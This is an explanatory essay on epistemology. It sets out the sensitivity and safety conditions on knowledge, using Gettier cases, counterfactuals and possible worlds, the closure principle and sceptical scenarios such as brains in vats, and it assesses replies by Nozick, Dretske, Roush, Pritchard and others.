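# Safety and sensitivity conditions on knowledge, tested on faulty and altered faculties

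## Why a true and reasonable belief can fall short of knowledge

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies what knowledge is, how people acquire it and how far it extends. One of its oldest questions is what separates knowing something from merely being right about it. The question concerns knowledge of facts, such as knowing that the train leaves at six, rather than knowing how to swim or knowing one's neighbours. Philosophers use the letter "p" to stand for any statement of such a fact, and ask what must be true for a person to know that p.

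A true belief is not always knowledge. In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates observes that a jury may reach a true verdict only because a skilled speaker persuaded it, or on the strength of hearsay, and that such a jury does not know what happened. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* describes a simpler case, in which a dealer asks Dylan which card lies on top of a freshly shuffled euchre deck. Dylan is fond of jacks and comes to believe that it is the jack of hearts. The belief is true, but Dylan had only a 1 in 32 chance of being right and did not know which card it was.

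What Dylan lacked, it seems, was any good reason, and until 1963 most epistemologists thought that good reasons were all he lacked. On their analysis, a person knows that p if and only if

1. p is true,
2. the person believes that p, and
3. the person is justified in believing that p.

Each of the three conditions is necessary, and together they are supposed to be enough for knowledge. "Justified" means, roughly, that the belief is reasonable or proper for that person to hold. Roderick Chisholm wrote of having adequate evidence and A. J. Ayer of having the right to be sure, but both accounts had the same three-part structure.

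Most epistemologists accept that a justified belief can be false, because if justification required evidence that guaranteed truth, people would know next to nothing about the world around them. Even when Dylan sees the jack of hearts face up on the table, his evidence doesn't guarantee that the card is there, since a hallucination could look just the same. If justification did guarantee truth, no justified belief could be true by luck. But since good reasons can lead to a false belief, they can also lead to a belief that is true only by luck.

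Suppose a woman glances at a station clock that reads noon and believes that it is noon. She is right, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. The example comes from Bertrand Russell's *Human Knowledge* (1948). In *My Philosophical Development*, Russell (1959) was already calling it the "stock example", and he used it there only to show that some true beliefs are not knowledge, without mentioning justification. But trusting an ordinary public clock is about as reasonable as everyday belief gets, so the case also shows that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge.

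Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, turned this sort of case against the analysis itself. Smith has strong evidence that his friend Jones owns a Ford. Jones has owned one for as long as Smith can remember, and has just offered him a ride in one. Smith has no idea where his other friend, Brown, is, but he picks a place name at random and forms the belief that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. His evidence about the Ford supports this belief too, because an either-or statement is true whenever one of its halves is. In fact, Jones has no Ford and is driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and justified, but hardly anyone who has considered the case thinks that it is knowledge.

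Gettier's argument rests on two assumptions, which he stated at the outset. The first is that a justified belief can be false. The second is that if someone is justified in believing one claim, correctly deduces another from it, and accepts the other on that basis, he is justified in believing that claim too. A defender of the old analysis can reject either assumption, but rejecting the first leads back to requiring that justification guarantee truth, and rejecting the second means that careful deduction can lead from a reasonable belief to an unreasonable one. Most philosophers instead looked for a further condition to add to the analysis.

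Forbidding false premises is an obvious fix, since Smith reasoned from a falsehood about Jones, but a case Brian Skyrms devised in 1967 shows that it is not enough. Pete knows that Sure-Fire matches have always lit when struck and that he is holding one, so he concludes that it will light. But his match is the first defective one ever made, and friction cannot light it. It lights because a freak burst of radiation hits it just as he strikes it. Pete reasoned only from true premises, yet he did not know that the match would light.

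Goldman (1967) offered a different diagnosis in *A Causal Theory of Knowing*. Smith's belief is true because Brown is in Barcelona, but that fact played no part in causing Smith's belief. If Smith had read a letter from Brown postmarked Barcelona, he might have known. Goldman therefore proposed that knowledge requires a causal connection between the fact and the belief. This condition explains why Smith lacks knowledge, and why the woman who reads the station clock does too, since the position of its hands no longer depends on the time. But many philosophers came to think that what is missing has less to do with what caused the belief than with how easily the person could have been mistaken. The woman would have been mistaken if she had walked past five minutes later. Turning this idea into a condition on knowledge requires a way to describe what could have happened.

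### Possible worlds and closeness

A possible world is a complete way things could have been. The actual world is one possible world. In another, the reader had tea instead of coffee this morning, and little else differs apart from what followed from that. A world is close, or nearby, if it differs little from the actual world.

Take a glass standing on a kitchen table, and the sentence "If the glass had fallen, it would have broken." Most people would accept it. They would not withdraw it on hearing that bubble wrap might have materialised around the glass in mid-air, or that a wizard might have made it unbreakable, which are the examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019). Such things are possible, but they belong to worlds that differ from ours far more than a fall requires. So the sentence is true because the glass breaks in all the closest worlds in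 which it falls. Philosophers call sentences of this form counterfactuals, and the general rule, in its simplest version, is

"If A were so, B would be so" is true if and only if B holds in all the closest worlds where A holds.

The conditional that matters most for knowledge is "if p were false, q would be the case". It is true if q holds in the nearest worlds where p is false.

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis worked out the rule in the late 1960s and early 1970s. In *Counterfactuals and Comparative Possibility*, Lewis (1973) explained why the rule uses closeness. No world is exactly like ours apart from A, because one difference always brings others. If the glass falls, something must have knocked it, and the air around it moves. So the rule can only require a world that differs no more than it must for A to hold. How to weigh one difference against another is vague. This did not trouble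 Lewis, since people compare cities and personalities without any agreed measure, and counterfactuals are vague in the same places. The vagueness is more of a problem for the theory of knowledge, because disputes over whether somebody knows something will often depend on whether some world is close, and there is no agreed way to measure that.

How far from the actual world one has to look depends on the supposition. "If the glass had fallen, it would have broken" is true, and so is "If the glass had fallen in a box full of padding, it would not have broken." They are consistent because the closest worlds where the glass falls have no box.

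In the station clock case, suppose it were five past twelve instead of noon. In the closest worlds where that is so, the hands still stand at twelve, and the woman who glances up still believes it is noon. Her belief is not sensitive, because a sensitive belief is one that the person would not have held, by the same method, if it had been false. It is also not safe, because a safe belief is one that could not easily have been false when formed by the same method.

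The closeness relevant to safety may not be the similarity that governs counterfactuals. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* reports that John Hawthorne has argued for this distinction. When we judge a counterfactual, we normally keep the past as it was and change things only around the moment in question. But a world in which the clock stopped at three minutes to twelve has a different past from ours, and it still looks like the sort of near miss that matters to whether the woman knows.

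### Why one cannot turn a counterfactual round

Sensitivity and safety are different conditions, though they can look like one condition stated forwards and backwards. Sensitivity requires roughly that if the belief were false, she would not hold it, and safety that if she held it, it would be true. In ordinary logic, turning an "if" sentence round in this way is called contraposition. For example, if every square is a rectangle, then whatever is not a rectangle is not a square. Contraposition often seems to work for counterfactuals as well. If flipping the switch up would turn the light on, then it seems that if the light were off, the switch would be down.

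Lewis found a case in which it fails. There was a party; Olga went and Boris did not. Boris had wanted to go and stayed at home only to avoid Olga. Olga, for her part, badly wanted to see Boris, and each had reliable news of where the other was. Consider two sentences:

- If Boris had gone to the party, Olga would still have gone.
- If Olga had not gone, Boris would still not have gone.

The former is true, since Boris's presence would only have made Olga keener to go. The latter is false, since Boris would gladly have gone if Olga had stayed away. It helps to order the possibilities by how much they differ from the actual evening.

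| Boris | Olga | Distance from the actual world |
|---|---|---|
| at home | at the party | none: this is what happened |
| at the party | at the party | near: Boris puts up with Olga for one evening |
| at the party | at home | further: something keeps Olga away, and Boris seizes the chance |
| at home | at home | further still: something keeps Olga away, and Boris stays in for no reason |

"If Boris had gone to the party, Olga would have gone" is true because Olga is there in the nearest world where Boris goes. "If Olga had stayed away, Boris would have stayed away" is false because Boris is at the party in the nearest world where she stays away, which is farther off. The two sentences are tested in different worlds, so one can be true while the other is false. *Counterfactuals*, a set of metaphysics course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, explains that the nearest world where B fails may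 be farther away than the nearest world where A holds, and that A can also hold in that more distant world.

Some philosophers disagree with Lewis and hold that contraposition is valid. They think the party example only seems to refute it because speakers widen the range of worlds they have in mind when they move from one sentence to the other. Iacona (2011), in *Counterfactual Fallacies*, agrees with Lewis that the inference is bad but thinks each "if" clause carries an unstated assumption that everything else is as much like our world as the supposition permits. These assumptions differ, so the second sentence is not the contrapositive of the first. The dispute matters a good deal for logic but little for knowledge. On all three accounts, an ordinary speaker who considers the two sentences ends up considering different worlds for each, and that is enough for a belief to meet one of the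 two conditions on knowledge and miss the other.

### What justification depends on

Whether the woman at the station is justified depends on what justification is, and epistemologists disagree about that. Internalists hold that justification depends only on a person's own mental states, such as experiences, memories and other beliefs. If two people have exactly the same mental states, they are justified in believing exactly the same things, whatever the world outside is like. Externalists hold that facts the person may be unaware of can matter too, most often the reliability of the method used to form the belief, meaning its tendency to produce mostly true beliefs.

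An example that Goldman used to make a point about perception also shows how internalists and externalists about justification can differ. One man looks at a vase. Another looks at a laser photograph of a vase that looks to him just like the real thing, and a real vase happens to be hidden behind it. Both believe, correctly, that there is a vase in front of them. Goldman's point was that the second man does not see the vase, because it has no part in producing his belief. An internalist will say that he is justified, exactly as much as the first man, if the rest of their mental lives match. An externalist can go either way. The second man is justified if what counts is how well eyesight does in general, but not if what counts is how well it does in front of photographs like this one.

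The division between internalism and externalism concerns justification, and it does not carry over neatly to knowledge. Any view on which knowledge requires truth already allows something outside the mind to matter, and an internalist about justification can add sensitivity or safety as an external requirement on knowledge. Many philosophers who looked for a condition to rule out luck dropped justification from their account of knowledge altogether. Whether that was wise is easier to judge from cases that separate justification, reliability and luck.

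### Four kinds of case

Most of the cases philosophers have used to show that a true and reasonable belief can fall short of knowledge involve a faculty, a standing capacity that produces beliefs, such as sight, hearing or memory. In some of these cases the faculty works properly but the surroundings are misleading. For example, a driver looks at a real barn in good light and believes that it is a barn, without knowing that nearly every other "barn" in the district is a painted front. His eyes work and the barn itself causes his belief, so even Goldman's causal requirement seems to be met. Only the fake barns nearby threaten his knowledge.

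In other cases, the faculty is broken but still produces a true belief. In the best-known one, a man has a brain lesion that, among other effects, makes him believe he has a brain lesion. His belief is true, and not by chance, because the lesion that causes the belief also makes it true. In Russell's clock example, a broken instrument also shows the right time, but only by chance.

A person can also have a reliable faculty without knowing about it. In one thought experiment, surgeons secretly fit a man with a device that measures the temperature around him and gives him correct beliefs about it. He finds himself convinced, for example, that it is 40 degrees, and he is right every time but cannot say why he believes it. Internalists and externalists are likely to disagree about whether he knows the temperature, because his method is reliable but he is aware of no reason to trust it.

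The last kind of case is the reverse of the stopped clock. The clock works and the woman reads it correctly, but a fault very nearly stopped it before she looked. Eyes or a memory can nearly fail in the same way. Many people are inclined to say that she knows the time, since nothing actually went wrong. But in some close worlds the fault did occur, and there she looks at the same clock in the same way and believes something false.

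## Sensitivity: would you have believed it if it were false?

Robert Nozick built a theory of knowledge around sensitivity in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). As Nozick (1988) set it out in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridgement of the relevant chapter, a person knows that p if and only if

1. p is true,
2. the person believes that p,
3. if p were false, the person would not believe that p, and
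4. if p were true, the person would believe that p.

Condition 3 is sensitivity and condition 4 is adherence. Nozick calls meeting both "tracking the truth", and he does not include justification among his conditions.

Sensitivity by itself explains many cases in which a reasonable belief is true by luck. In Nozick's variant of a Gettier case, two people are in his office, and he has strong evidence that one of them owns a Ford. That person doesn't own one, but the other, a stranger to him, does. His belief that somebody in the office owns a Ford is true, but he would have believed it even if nobody there had owned one. Similarly, a man might conclude from the tiny odds of winning that his lottery ticket has lost, before anyone has announced the results. Most people would say that he doesn't know this, and he would still believe it if the ticket had won. Blome-Tillmann's *Sensitivity Actually*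 lists these two kinds of case among the main evidence for sensitivity. The only other item on the list is our apparent inability to know that we are not brains in vats.

Friends who read Nozick's draft told him that Fred Dretske had proposed something similar ten years earlier. In "Conclusive Reasons" (1971), Dretske held that a belief based on certain reasons is knowledge only if those reasons would have been absent had the belief been false. Suppose a woman believes, from its sour smell, that the milk has gone off. She knows this only if the milk would not smell that way had it not gone off. Dretske's counterfactual connects the belief to the fact only through the reason, while Nozick's connects them directly.

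### The person in the tank

Nozick needed adherence because of one case. A person floats in a tank, oblivious to everything around him, while operators stimulate his brain. They happen to make him believe that he is floating in a tank and having his brain stimulated. He doesn't know that he is in a tank, even though his belief is true and seems to meet Goldman's causal requirement, since his being in the tank is part of what causes it.

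His belief is also sensitive. In the nearest worlds where he is not in the tank, nobody is stimulating his brain, and the thought that he is in a tank never occurs to him. But his belief fails the adherence condition, which requires that he would believe he was in the tank if he were in it. The operators could have given him any belief they liked, and in some close worlds he is in the same tank and they make him believe that he is on a beach.

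This verdict depends on an unusual reading of condition 4. On the simple rule for counterfactuals, if p is true, the closest world where p is true is the actual world. Condition 4 would then follow from conditions 1 and 2, as Melchior (2021) notes in *Sensitivity and Inductive Knowledge Revisited*. Nozick wanted condition 4 to require that the person also believe p in the other close worlds where p is true.

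Nozick also applied adherence to a case of Gilbert Harman's. Somebody kills a dictator, and the newspapers report it in their first edition. Later every newspaper and broadcaster falsely denies it, and everyone who hears the denials stops believing the report. One man misses the denials and keeps believing the report. Nozick thought that this man doesn't know the dictator was killed, because he would have given up the belief if he had heard the denials.

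Few later defenders of sensitivity have kept adherence. A birdwatcher who gets a clear view of a heron through a gap in the reeds surely knows that a heron is there. But the bird could easily have been standing a foot to the left, and then she would have concluded that there was none. Her method often misses herons, but that is no reason to doubt it when it finds one. Anyone who drops adherence for this reason needs another explanation of why the person in the tank lacks knowledge.

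### The grandmother and the need for methods

A grandmother sees that her grandson is well when he visits. If he were ill, he would not have come, and the family would have told her he was well to spare her the worry. She knows that he is well, even though she would still believe it if he were not, so condition 3 is too strong as it stands.

Nozick's solution was to hold fixed the way in which she forms her belief. Where M is the method the person actually uses, the last two conditions become:

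- If p were false, and the person used M to arrive at a belief about whether p, the person would not believe, by M, that p.
- If p were true, and the person used M to arrive at a belief about whether p, the person would believe, by M, that p.

The grandmother's method is looking at the boy, so what she would believe on the family's word no longer matters. If he were ill and she looked at him, she would see that something was wrong.

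Barrington (2020), in *Where Tracking Loses Traction*, traces the trouble to a familiar problem about causation. Suppose a thrown rock breaks a window, but a bird would have flown into the window and broken it if nobody had thrown the rock. The rock still caused the breakage. In the same way, the boy's health causes the grandmother's belief, even though her family would have lied to her and produced the same belief if he had been ill. Dretske's version avoids the difficulty because her reason is how the boy looks, and he would not look like that if he were ill. Nozick's version avoids it only if sight and hearsay count as different methods. They are easy to separate here, but he gave no general rule for telling methods apart, and how narrowly to describe them is a problem for every theory of this kind.

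### Hands, vats and closure

The best-known consequence of Nozick's theory is that closure fails if knowledge requires sensitivity. Closure is the principle that whoever knows p, and competently deduces q from p, knows q. It seems to be little more than a description of how people learn things by reasoning. For example, a woman might believe that she has hands and consider a sceptical story in which she is a handless brain in a vat, fed exactly the experiences she has now.

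1. Suppose that she had no hands. In the nearest worlds where that is so, she has had an accident, perhaps with a table saw. She would notice, and would not believe that she had hands. Her belief that she has hands is sensitive, and nothing else stops it from being knowledge.
2. If she has hands, then she is not a handless brain in a vat. She sees this and deduces that she is not one.
3. Suppose that she were a handless brain in a vat. Everything would seem to her just as it does now, and she would still believe that she was not one. Her belief that she is not a handless brain in a vat is not sensitive, so it is not knowledge.
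4. So she knows that she has hands, and she has competently deduced from this that she is not a handless brain in a vat, but she doesn't know that she isn't one.

The two beliefs differ in sensitivity because the nearest worlds where they are false are different. In the nearest worlds where she lacks hands, she is not in a vat but has lost them some other way, for example in an accident. The world where she is in a vat is much farther away, and her beliefs about her situation there are quite different from those she would have after an accident.

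Nozick welcomed the result. A sceptic argues that a person doesn't know she is not in a vat, that she would know it if she knew she had hands, and therefore that she doesn't know she has hands. The traditional reply, associated with G. E. Moore, is that she does know she has hands, and so also knows she is not in a vat. Both arguments rely on closure. Nozick rejected closure, so he could agree with the sceptic about the vat and with Moore about the hands. He added that the sceptic's two premises are at odds. The sceptic supports the first by pointing out that the person would still believe she wasn't in a vat if she were in one, which assumes that knowledge must vary with the facts. But Nozick thought that any condition requiring such variation was unlikely to carry over from a premise to everything that follows from it.

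Most philosophers have been unwilling to reject closure. Richard Feldman, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Closure Principles*, called its rejection "one of the least plausible ideas to come down the philosophical pike". Keith DeRose coined the term "abominable conjunctions" for sentences such as "I know that I have hands, but I don't know that I am not a handless brain in a vat."

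The problems go beyond scepticism. "I have hands" is logically equivalent to "I have hands and I am not a handless brain in a vat", and Nozick accepted that a person who knows a claim also knows any claim she knows to be equivalent to it. So the woman knows the longer sentence but doesn't know its second half. Nozick accepted this too, though it's hard to see how someone could know that two things are both true without knowing that each of them is. Other failures arise in more ordinary cases, such as Saul Kripke's example of a red barn among fakes.

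Baumann, in *Nozick's defense of closure*, replies that the usual form of closure is too permissive anyway. Suppose I read on a thermometer that it is 66 degrees, and so come to know the temperature. I also know that the thermometer reads 66. I deduce that the thermometer is right this time, and after enough repetitions I conclude that it is reliable. Nobody can learn this way that a thermometer is reliable. Baumann points out that Nozick had a more careful principle for knowledge by inference, which adds, roughly, that the person would not believe the premise if the conclusion were false. The thermometer argument fails this test, because I would still believe that it was 66 degrees if the thermometer were wrong. The argument from having hands to not being a brain in a vat also fails, since a brain in a vat would still believe that it had hands.

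Baumann's point makes the failure of closure look less arbitrary. But as a reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews observes, it doesn't remove the abominable conjunctions, because the woman still knows that she has hands and doesn't know that she is not in a vat.

### Rubbish chutes and ravens

People know many things they have not observed because they have observed similar things. Ernest Sosa argued that a sensitivity condition rules out such knowledge. In his example, Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in his block of flats, and a few moments later he believes that it is in the basement. The chute has always worked, so surely he knows where the bag is. But if the bag were not in the basement, it would presumably have snagged on the way down, and Ernie would still believe that it had arrived. Jonathan Vogel gave a similar example, in which sixty golfers are about to play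 a very difficult hole. A spectator knows that they will not all score a hole-in-one, but would still believe this if they were all going to.

Kelly Becker, a defender of sensitivity, accepts that beliefs like Ernie's are insensitive and denies that they are knowledge. On this view, Ernie knows only that the bag is very probably in the basement. But people ordinarily think they know that the sun will rise tomorrow, not just that it probably will.

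Kevin Wallbridge denies that Ernie's belief is insensitive. He argues that a snag in such a reliable chute would be a small miracle, and that it would take less of a change for Ernie to have been busy with something else and never dropped the bag. Then the bag would not be in the basement, and Ernie would not believe it was. This argument requires a backtracking reading of the counterfactual, which lets the past differ from how it was.

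Melchior argues that neither side is right, because some inductive beliefs are sensitive and others are not. In one of his cases, Carl has seen many black ravens and infers that the next one will be black. If it were not black, it would be a rare albino, and the ravens he has seen would still be black, so he would still expect a black one. His belief is insensitive, whether or not we allow backtracking. In another case, a lazy examiner throws a die to choose one grade for all the students, and they all get a B. Rachel knows nothing about the die. She hears from many classmates, some better prepared than she was and some worse, that they got a B, and infers that she did too. Her belief is sensitive, because if she had got another grade, so would they, and they would have told her.

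Melchior holds that Carl and Rachel are in equally good positions, and that a theory on which only Rachel knows is therefore mistaken. A defender of sensitivity could answer that the positions aren't equal, because the throw of the die connects Rachel's evidence to her grade, whereas nothing comparable connects the ravens Carl has seen to the colour of the next one. An externalist may say that this real difference matters even though Rachel is unaware of it. But it doesn't make it plausible that Carl doesn't know the next raven will be black.

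### Where to mention the method

The chute also matters to a more technical dispute. Nozick's final version mentions the method in both halves of the conditional, but it is the mention in the "if" part that restricts which worlds count. Zhao (2025), in *On Mentioning Belief-Formation Methods in Sensitivity Subjunctives*, distinguishes two versions:

- **Method in the "if" part:** in the closest world where p is false *and the person uses M*, the person does not believe p.
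- **Method in the "then" part:** in the closest world where p is false, the person does not believe p *by M*.

If the method goes in the "then" part, a belief can pass simply because the person would have used some other method if p had been false. Both versions allow that Nozick's grandmother knows. To separate them, Zhao gives her such poor eyesight that she could mistake a sick person for a healthy one, and keeps the family who would lie to her. She looks at her grandson and correctly believes that he is well, but only by luck. If he were ill, she would rely on her family instead of her eyes. So her belief passes if the method goes in the "then" part, even though she could not have told by looking that he was ill. If the method goes in the "if" part, we have to imagine her looking at him when he is ill. She would then wrongly believe that he is well, so her belief fails.

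Ernie's case gives the opposite result. His method includes seeing the bag go down the chute. If we put the method in the "if" part, the worlds where he was too busy to drop the bag don't count. That leaves only worlds where the bag snagged, and his belief is insensitive. If we put the method in the "then" part, the worlds where he was too busy do count, and his belief is sensitive.

| Case | Does the person know? | Method in the "if" part | Method in the "then" part |
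|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmother with good eyes, family would lie | yes | sensitive | sensitive |
| Grandmother with poor eyes, family would lie | no | not sensitive | sensitive |
| Grandmother with poor eyes, on her own | no | not sensitive | not sensitive |
| Ernie and the rubbish chute | yes | not sensitive | sensitive |

Neither version gets every case right, and choosing between them case by case would deprive the theory of its explanatory power. Becker could reply that sensitivity is only one requirement among several. He also requires that the method produce mostly true beliefs, both in the actual world and in most nearby worlds, and poor eyesight doesn't meet that requirement. Zhao rejects the general form of this reply. The grandmother with poor eyes fails to know for the same reason whether or not her family is there, so if sensitivity doesn't explain her failure in one case, we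 should doubt that it explains her failure in the other.

The induction part of the dilemma seems harder to escape, because Melchior's raven is a problem on either version. In the nearest world with a non-black raven, Carl reasons exactly as he does now, and no closer world avoids the problem as the one with the busy Ernie does.

Putting the method in the "then" part also changes what the theory implies about scepticism. A brain in a vat has no eyes, so it cannot believe anything by sight. If the woman believes by sight that she is not in a vat, her belief is sensitive, because she would not believe it by sight if she were in one. Tim Black defends sensitivity this way and argues that it is then compatible with closure. But this version no longer explains why we seem unable to know that we are not in vats, and that explanation drew many people to sensitivity.

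### Knowing that one's belief is not false

Vogel also objects that if knowledge requires sensitivity, nobody can ever know that a belief of theirs is not false. Suppose Omar tells you that his shoes are new, and you believe him. You also believe that you do not falsely believe that Omar has new shoes. If you know about the shoes, you surely know this as well. But if this second belief were false, you would falsely believe that Omar has new shoes, and so you would still think that you were not mistaken. The second belief is therefore not sensitive, and the same reasoning applies to any belief.

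Some defenders of sensitivity answer that we confuse this belief with a similar one, "I truly believe that Omar has new shoes." The second belief is false if the shoes are old or if you have no belief about them. In the nearest worlds where it is false, you don't believe that his shoes are new, so you don't believe that you truly believe it. The second belief is therefore sensitive and can be knowledge. The answer is correct about the second belief, but it leaves you knowing that you have a true belief about Omar's shoes without knowing that you don't have a false one.

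Topey gives a better reply in *Saving Sensitivity*. A man believes that he has hands because he does have them. He also sees that if he has hands, he doesn't falsely believe that he has them, so he believes that too. This second belief isn't sensitive, but it responds to the facts through the first. Topey concludes that sensitivity is only an imperfect sign of what matters, which is whether a belief responds to the facts. Philosophers have usually met each counterexample by adding a clause, and Topey thinks the resulting conditions are bound to look arbitrary unless they start from an account of that responsiveness.

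Peter Murphy and Tim Black propose a clause of this sort, taken from DeRose. A person can know an insensitive conclusion that she has inferred from something she knows, unless the falsity of the conclusion would explain why she falsely believed the premise. If you falsely believed that Omar has new shoes, the falsity of your belief would not explain why you held it, so you can know that you don't falsely believe it. Being a brain in a vat would explain why you falsely believed that you had hands, so you still don't know that you are not one. But Zhao points out that the clause does not help with Ernie's case, because what Ernie knows about the chute's history does not logically imply that this bag is in the basement.

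Sherrilyn Roush makes a larger change. Roush (2012), in *Sensitivity and Closure*, replaces counterfactuals with probabilities. A person tracks p if

P(she does not believe p | p is false) > s, and
P(she believes p | p is true) > t,

where s and t are high thresholds. Roush prefers probability to closeness because a world can be very similar to ours and still not matter. Suppose a tiny cosmic ray could vaporise the tree in front of you and sit in its place, looking just like a tree. That would change the world less than landscapers arriving with a truck to dig the tree up. But it is so improbable that it doesn't threaten your knowledge that there is a tree.

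Roush also stops treating sensitivity as necessary for knowledge. A person can know something either by tracking it or by inferring it from other things. In an earlier version, the inference could start from anything the person knew, so small chances of error could build up over many inferences until someone counted as knowing things they were hardly sensitive to. The revised version requires the person to track the premises and allows only a fixed number of steps. If s is the person's sensitivity to the premise and z measures how firmly belief in the conclusion depends on belief in the premise, Roush calculates that sensitivity to the conclusion is at least s × z after one step. With s and z both at 0.95, the minimum is 0.90 after one step, 0.86 after two and 0.81 after three.

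The calculation assumes that the person is at least as likely to lack the belief in the premise when the conclusion is false as when the premise is false. This assumption fails for hands and vats. Most people without hands know that they have none, but a handless brain in a vat would believe that it had them. If someone believes she is not in a vat only because she believes she has hands, she would almost certainly keep both beliefs in a vat, so her sensitivity to not being in one is close to zero, not 0.90.

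*Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* returns to Dretske's idea that knowledge requires reasons that would not obtain if the belief were false. Defenders of this view say that it preserves closure and blocks scepticism. Whether it does depends on what counts as a reason. Seeing your hands would meet the requirement, because you could not see them if you were in a vat, but an experience exactly like seeing them would not, because you could have that experience in a vat.

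Melchior instead holds that sensitivity is a requirement on checking, and that a person can know things she has not checked. On this view, Ernie can know that the rubbish is in the basement, but his method counts as checking only if it would have revealed a snag.

### Does safety do the explaining?

All these revisions depend on sensitivity explaining at least the cases that first made it attractive, which Blome-Tillmann denies. Hannah turns on the television to watch the Wimbledon final, but because of a technical fault the BBC is showing last year's final, and she sees Federer win. Federer has also just won this year's final. Hannah doesn't know that he has just won, and sensitivity seems to explain why, since she would have believed it even if he had lost.

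Now suppose she believes that Federer *actually* just won, where "actually" refers to her own world, @. If Federer won in @, then it is true in every possible world that he won in @, just as it is true everywhere that it is sunny in Rome at noon, if it is. So her belief is not false in any possible world, and on the standard account of counterfactuals it is automatically sensitive. But she is no better informed than before. The same problem arises without this use of "actually", which some may distrust. Suppose she believes that either Federer just won or 4657 is a prime number, but has no idea whether 4657 is prime. Because 4657 is prime, her belief could not have been false, and it is sensitive for that reason alone.

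Blome-Tillmann argues that Hannah's three beliefs fall short of knowledge for the same reason, and that the reason cannot be insensitivity because two of them are sensitive. Safety can explain all three cases if it requires that she could not easily have formed a false belief by the same method. Watching that broadcast could easily have led her to believe falsely that Federer had won, so all three of her beliefs are unsafe. One could instead require that her method could not easily have produced an insensitive belief. But Hannah's method fails this test because it could easily have produced a false belief, and false beliefs are always insensitive. Blome-Tillmann concludes that Hannah fails to know because her beliefs are unsafe.

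Topey responds by also counting impossible worlds that a person cannot rule out by reflection alone. Hannah cannot tell by reflection that Federer won in her world, so her belief about what actually happened is not sensitive after all. This works well for beliefs about what "actually" happened, but less clearly for the belief about 4657, since a few minutes' arithmetic would let her rule out that the number is divisible.

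Safety, for its part, does not explain why we seem not to know that we are not brains in vats. Blome-Tillmann accepts this, and has argued elsewhere that we sometimes do know that we are not. Topey objects more generally that if something is true in every nearby world, anyone who believes it in all of them has a safe belief, even if their belief has nothing to do with its being true.

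## Safety: could you easily have been wrong?

Sensitivity depends on the nearest world where a belief is false, and safety on the nearby worlds where the person holds it. Ernest Sosa and Timothy Williamson proposed safety conditions on knowledge in the 1990s, and Duncan Pritchard defended another in the 2000s. Their formulations are:

- Sosa: if the person were to believe that p, p would be true.
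- Williamson: if one knows, one could not easily have been wrong in a similar case.
- Pritchard: a belief is safe if and only if it continues to be true in most nearby worlds where the person forms a belief about the matter in the same way as in the actual world, and in all the very close ones.

Sosa's condition is a counterfactual, and on the simplest rule for counterfactuals every true belief would trivially meet it, as with Nozick's adherence condition. Sosa adopts Nozick's solution and requires p to be true in every close world where the person believes it on the same basis.

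Williamson speaks of cases instead of worlds. A case is like a possible world with one person and one time singled out. For a person to know something, he allows no error in close cases. Suppose a man looks at a tree and correctly believes that it is 600 inches tall. He cannot tell 600 inches from 601 by sight, so he could easily have held the same belief if the tree had been 601 inches tall, and he doesn't know its height to the inch. Williamson acknowledges that his condition is circular. Whether two cases are similar enough to matter depends partly on whether we would say that the person knows, so nobody could use safety to find out who knows what without already having some grasp of knowledge.

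Pritchard hoped to avoid this circle by starting from luck. On his account, an event is lucky for someone if it matters to her and happens in the actual world but not in a wide class of nearby worlds with the same relevant initial conditions. Luck comes in degrees. A man is luckier if a sniper's bullet misses him by a centimetre than if it misses by a metre, because the world in which it hits him is closer. Pritchard therefore gives more weight to closer worlds. A false belief in a very close world rules out knowledge, but a few false beliefs in slightly more distant worlds do not.

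An earlier version of Pritchard's definition required a belief to be true only in most nearby worlds. As Dutant (2010) points out in *Two Notions Of Safety*, many lucky beliefs satisfy that version, including a ticket-holder's belief that his lottery ticket has lost. Dutant thinks the two-part version is mostly a change of wording, since "very close" now marks the boundary that "close" marks for the other two. He is nearly right, but Pritchard's view still differs from theirs when someone would be wrong in a good many of the remaining nearby worlds. Few of the standard examples depend on that difference.

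The belief of the woman at the station fails all three conditions. None of these conditions requires a person to hold the belief in every close world. If you see a car coming down the road, it doesn't matter that you might have turned to look at a squirrel and formed no belief about the car. So the birdwatcher who glimpses a heron through the reeds has a safe belief, although she might easily have missed the bird. But safety alone is not enough for knowledge. Nozick's person in the tank seems to have a safe belief too, because in every world where the operators make him believe he is in a tank, he is in one.

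### Safe but insensitive, sensitive but unsafe

Neither condition entails the other. The woman's belief that she is not a brain in a vat is insensitive. But if vat worlds are remote, the belief is safe, because she holds it truly in every close world.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts a case of Goldman's in which a belief is sensitive but not safe. Mary takes her temperature with an unreliable thermometer, which happens to read 38°C, her actual temperature, and she believes it. Her belief is sensitive because in the nearest world where her temperature is different, her son distracts her and she forms no belief about it. But it is not safe, because in another close world nobody interrupts her and the thermometer reads 38°C when her temperature is 39°C.

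This doesn't quite work on Nozick's final wording, which covers only worlds where the person uses the method to arrive at a belief, but a change to the example fixes that. Suppose that in the nearest world where Mary's temperature is not 38, the thermometer would show 36, but that in some other close worlds where it is not 38, the thermometer would be stuck at 38. Her belief is sensitive even on Nozick's wording, because in the nearest of these worlds she would not believe that her temperature was 38. It is still unsafe, because she would falsely believe this in the worlds where the thermometer is stuck. A belief can meet one condition and not the other because sensitivity depends only on the nearest world where p is false, however far away that is, whereas safety depends on all and only the close worlds.

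### Closure and the sceptic

This difference lets a safety theorist keep closure where Nozick had to give it up. Suppose the woman safely believes that she has hands. Then there is no close world where she forms that belief in the same way and is wrong. If she would form it in the same way even if she were a handless brain in a vat, then no close world is a vat world. She therefore could not easily be wrong in believing that she is not in a vat, and she can know both that she has hands and that she is not in a vat.

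Safety theorists differ over why the vat doesn't threaten her knowledge. Pritchard says she would form her belief in a different way in the vat, where she would only receive images of her hands instead of seeing them. Williamson holds that a person's evidence is everything she knows. A brain in a vat knows much less than she does, so its evidence is worse and its case is not similar to hers. Sosa sometimes says that the vat world is far away. On Pritchard's explanation, she could know that she has hands even if kidnappers had very nearly put her in a vat last night, but on Sosa's she could not.

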